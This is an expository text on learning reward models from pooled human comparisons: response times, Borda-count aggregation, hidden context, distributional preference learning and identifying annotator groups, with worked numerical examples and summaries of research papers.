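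Using response times also changed the estimated strength of people's preferences. The new estimates implied that people were more patient, meaning that a delay reduced the value of a payment by less. Echenique and colleagues consider these estimates more credible because the model predicts choices better. Better predictions support this view but don't prove it. To use the method, the researcher must also specify how utility depends on the features of the options, which is much easier for dates and sums of money than for pages of text.

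Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank for the kind of data that developers use to train reward models. It compares response times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator, and assumes that faster choices in the group reflect stronger preferences. It uses only the order of the times, so differences in speed between annotators don't matter.

Suppose an annotator makes one pick in 2 seconds and another in 6 seconds. Let g be the reward model's score gap for the fast pick and h its gap for the slow one, each counted in favour of the chosen answer. The loss is

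−log( exp(g) / (exp(g) + exp(h) + 1) ) − log( exp(h) / (exp(h) + 1) ).

The first term is small when the fast pick has the larger gap, and the second is small when the slow pick's gap is well above zero. The loss is 0.72 if g is 2 and h is 1, and 1.53 if g is 1 and h is 2. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases because it ignores the times. When the group has only one pick, the two losses are equal.

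In tests with simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data. It also recovered the sizes of the true utility gaps more accurately. Most of this advantage depended on the response times, since the method did notably worse when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled them.

Real response times were much less useful. They gave poor results when Kaufmann and colleagues used them to train reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, with four judgments of each pair. The researchers suggest that the times were misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and give reasons for it. They then tried two other signals of preference strength instead. Annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on *RewardBench 2* by 0.6 percentage points over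 the Bradley–Terry model, a gain that was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points.

Agreement has the same weakness as consistency, since four people may all pick an answer because its advantage is easy to see, even if none of them cares much about it. *RewardBench 2* also tests whether a reward model puts the best answer first, so a higher score doesn't show that the gaps between utilities are more accurate. To test the gaps, developers could ask annotators whether they would rather receive answer B for certain or a coin toss between A and C, then compare their choices with those the learned utilities predict.

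## Choices pooled from many people

Researchers seldom have enough choices from each person to fit a separate utility function. The surveys behind the 2010 disability weights, for example, collected about 13 choices from each respondent but covered 220 health states. When researchers fit one function to everybody's choices, the model counts both disagreement between people and one person's changes of mind as noise.

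Suppose 60% of people favour answer A over answer B by 3 units, 40% favour B by 6, and each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The first group picks A 95.3% of the time and the second 0.2%, so the share of picks that go to A is

0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.573.

The fitted model puts A ahead by log(0.573/0.427) = 0.29. Yet the average gap is

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6,

so B has the higher average utility, assuming that a unit means the same for both groups. This is the problem of the spicy and mild dishes again, with two groups of people in place of good days and bad ones.

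Now suppose the researcher checks the fitted ranking against a majority vote of the same crowd. A wins the vote 60% to 40%, so the two rankings agree and the check passes. The check doesn't reveal the problem because the vote, like the fit, ignores how much more the minority cares.

### Ranking by Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the annotator's instructions. They prove that a model fitted to choices affected by hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule.

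An option's Borda count is the average probability that people pick it over another option. In the first example, A won 161 of its 200 comparisons, B won 100 and C won 39, so their Borda counts are 80.5%, 50% and 19.5%.

The proof uses the fact that at the best fit, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If we also count each option as drawing with itself, this means that

Borda count of A = average of σ(u(A) − u(z)) over all options z,

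where σ is the logistic function from the section on reward models. The right-hand side is the same function for every option, and it increases with the option's utility. An option with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher learned utility.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate utility for each option. The mathematics is older than its use in AI. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation to Zermelo and a close version of the theorem to 2009.

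Reward models don't satisfy the last assumption, because a network's scores for different answers depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of features can then rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less. Developers also often reduce several annotators' judgments of a pair to the majority label before fitting. This changes the voting rule to one that ranks options by how many others they beat. In Xing's example, that rule would put A first, whereas the ordinary fit put B first.

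### How Borda count departs from average utility

If people choose without error, an option's Borda count depends on how many other options each person ranks below it, not on how far below. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and seriously harms the students who need the money.

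Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order does match the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. But they also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, because groups with different average utilities can make the same choices. For example, if everyone favoured A by 0.29, people would pick A as often as the 60/40 crowd does, but A would have the higher average utility.

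With more than two options, Borda count can favour a compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which three equally large groups of readers compare summaries of different lengths. The table shows each group's utilities and the Borda counts that result if each reader chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model.

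| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary ranks first, although it has the lowest average utility. Its lead is so small that, with a realistic amount of data, the researcher would probably conclude that readers hardly care about length, even though two-thirds of them care a great deal.

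Borda count also depends on which other options are in the data. Suppose the 60/40 crowd also judges answer C, a copy of B with an obvious typing error. Everyone picks B over C, and A beats C 57% of the time, just as often as it beats B. A's Borda count is still 57%, but B's is now (43% + 100%)/2, or about 71%, so B gets the higher utility even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which tend to produce many versions of the same answer.

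Shirali and colleagues looked for such effects in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the responses to estimate how Republicans, Democrats and others valued the four possible answers. Borda count ranked the third answer first, although each group ranked it only second or third. Average utility was highest for "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner. The respondents were describing their own plans, so nobody needed to pick one answer for all of them, but the example shows that the two rules can produce different winners when the numbers are realistic.

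### Learning a distribution instead of a number

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which a model gives each option a range of possible utilities. One version learns a mean m and a standard deviation s for each option, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ).

This is Thurstone's law with a different amount of variation for each option. A large s suggests that people disagree about the option or judge it inconsistently.

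The researchers tested the method on comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions. Half of the labels showed which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful, but the models' training data did not indicate which instructions applied. Differences between the answers' mean utilities accounted for 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower figures for the combined data show that the method detected the mixture. However, 0.53 came from mixed data in the first version and from harmlessness data alone in the second, so the figure is hard to interpret without a comparison.

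They also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The two distributional models did worse when the researchers compared mean utilities, at 31% and 32%. Scoring each answer by a very low point in its range instead reduced the rates to 20% and 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these scores, so they tested only which answers the models would have rewarded.

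The method doesn't solve the 60/40 problem. Under the formula above, whichever of two options people pick more often must have the higher mean, so A would still come first.

Researchers have since tried other approaches. *AllotNet* (2026), which studies moral judgments about humanitarian aid, learns several sets of preference weights and uses recorded information to decide which to apply. This can work only if that information includes the relevant context. *The Sign Estimator* finds that the standard fit can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes another way to combine the choices.

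### Why pairs can hide the groups

If a researcher knew which people belonged to which group, they could fit a separate utility function for each group. But if each person makes only one binary choice, it can be impossible to identify the groups from the choices.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a crowd in which half the people want exactly the opposite of what the other half want. If the first half favours one answer by g, the second half favours the other by g, and the share of picks that go to the first answer is

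0.5 × σ(g) + 0.5 × σ(−g) = 0.5.

This holds for every pair, whatever the size of g. Two strongly opposed groups therefore produce the same data as people with no preferences, no matter how many people take part. Chidambaram and colleagues first posted the paper in May 2024, and later work on pooled preferences cites it for the claim that binary choices cannot reveal hidden groups.

The proof shows only that some crowds are indistinguishable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had already proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that pooled comparisons almost always determine the utilities of exactly two Bradley–Terry groups. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), this requires at least five options, with every pair compared.

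Counting the unknowns suggests why. With four options, the researcher has six choice frequencies but seven unknowns (three utility gaps for each group and the relative size of the groups). Five options give ten frequencies and nine unknowns. The exceptions include the two opposed halves. Even in the other cases, the researcher must assume two groups, each with logistic noise, and must measure the frequencies very precisely.

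### Asking for the best of three

Adding a third option to each question can reveal the groups. Suppose half of a crowd ranks summaries long, medium, short, and the other half ranks them short, medium, long. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. But when people pick the best of all three, nobody in the divided crowd picks medium, while about a third of people choosing at random would.

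Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 econometrics paper by Jeremy Fox and others. If each person picks the best of three or more options, and the options vary enough, the choices determine how preferences are distributed across the population. The result assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the noise has the form used in the Bradley–Terry model. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a similar result for Gaussian utilities. Best-of-three choices can reveal whether people who like one option also tend to like another, which binary choices can't do.

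The practical gain may be small. In a simulation, Chidambaram and colleagues created three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each simulated person. Their algorithm repeatedly guessed each person's type and trained a separate language model for each group. For the two opposed types, the best of these models correctly predicted 52% and 55% of preferences after training on pairs, and 58% for both after training on triples. Models trained on large amounts of data using the true types reached 76% and 77%.

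### Asking each person more than once

Repeated questions can separate disagreement between people from noise within each person. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows how to do this for a single pair of options. It compares how often one person gives different answers to the same question with how often two people give different answers. If the rates are equal, the disagreement is all noise within each person. The more the second rate exceeds the first, the more people differ in lasting ways. The table applies this method to the two crowds that pick A equally often.

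| Crowd | Two different people disagree | One person changes their answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% favour A by 3, 40% favour B by 6 | 49% | 6% |
| Everyone favours A by 0.29 | 49% | 49% |

The study of kidney patients found a pattern closer to the first row.

An even split could also come from people who have no opinion. Repeating the questions can't distinguish a lack of opinion from noise, so Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting some people decline to choose. They tested their method only on artificial data.

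Repeated choices from one person can use different pairs. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the distribution of preferences. In the divided crowd, anyone who picks long over medium will also pick medium over short, whereas someone who chooses by coin toss will do so only half the time. Fitting a full utility function for each person takes far more data. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of choices must grow with the number of parameters in the reward model.

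Finding the groups still doesn't settle whether A or B has the higher average utility. If the minority favoured B by 4 instead of 6, A would lead by 0.2 on average instead of trailing by 0.6. The only change in the data would be that members of the minority picked B 98.2% of the time instead of 99.8%. A few repeated choices per person can't reliably show such a small difference, and a slight change in how carefully people choose would also produce it.

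### A voting rule or nobody's preference

Pooled utilities can be defended as the result of a vote. A chatbot that behaves the same way for everyone has to settle disagreements somehow, and Borda count is a respectable method. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable options over divisive ones, though critics say it rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that using average utility instead could let the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

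The vote can still select an answer with much lower average utility than the best one. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let k be the log-odds that a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0. Halpern and colleagues report that when k is large, the best answer's average utility can be at least about k times the Borda winner's. No rule that uses only one comparison per person can guarantee a factor much below k/2. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

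On this reading, the target preference is the collective ranking of a particular population. When there are two options, a majority vote by a second random sample from that population is a fair test. With more options, majority votes can form loops, so the second sample's Borda counts are a better match. The researcher should also check whether the annotators resemble the people the system will serve, and whether the ranking stays the same when near-copies of an option are added or removed. Annotators may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants long summaries to win could lower the Borda count of the main rival, medium summaries, by claiming to like them least.

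A pooled utility can also be read as nobody's preference. In the 60/40 crowd, the fitted gap of 0.29 matches no member, since each has a gap of either 3 or −6. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry choosers cannot in general be represented by a single Bradley–Terry model. With three or more options, checking whether the log-odds around a loop sum to zero may therefore reveal the mixture.

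A researcher who takes this view should compare the learned utilities with each person's own ranking. For A and B, the learned ranking matches that of 60% of the crowd (a rank correlation of 1) and reverses that of the other 40% (−1), so the average correlation is 0.2, although the correlation with the majority's ranking is 1. The researcher therefore has to record who made each judgment and report agreement for each person or group, not just for the whole crowd.

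I think the choice between these readings should depend on how people will use the utilities. A disability weight has to be one number, so it makes sense to treat it as a collective judgment and publish how much people disagreed beside it. There is less reason to apply the majority's preference for long or short answers to every user of a chatbot that can ask each of them which they want.
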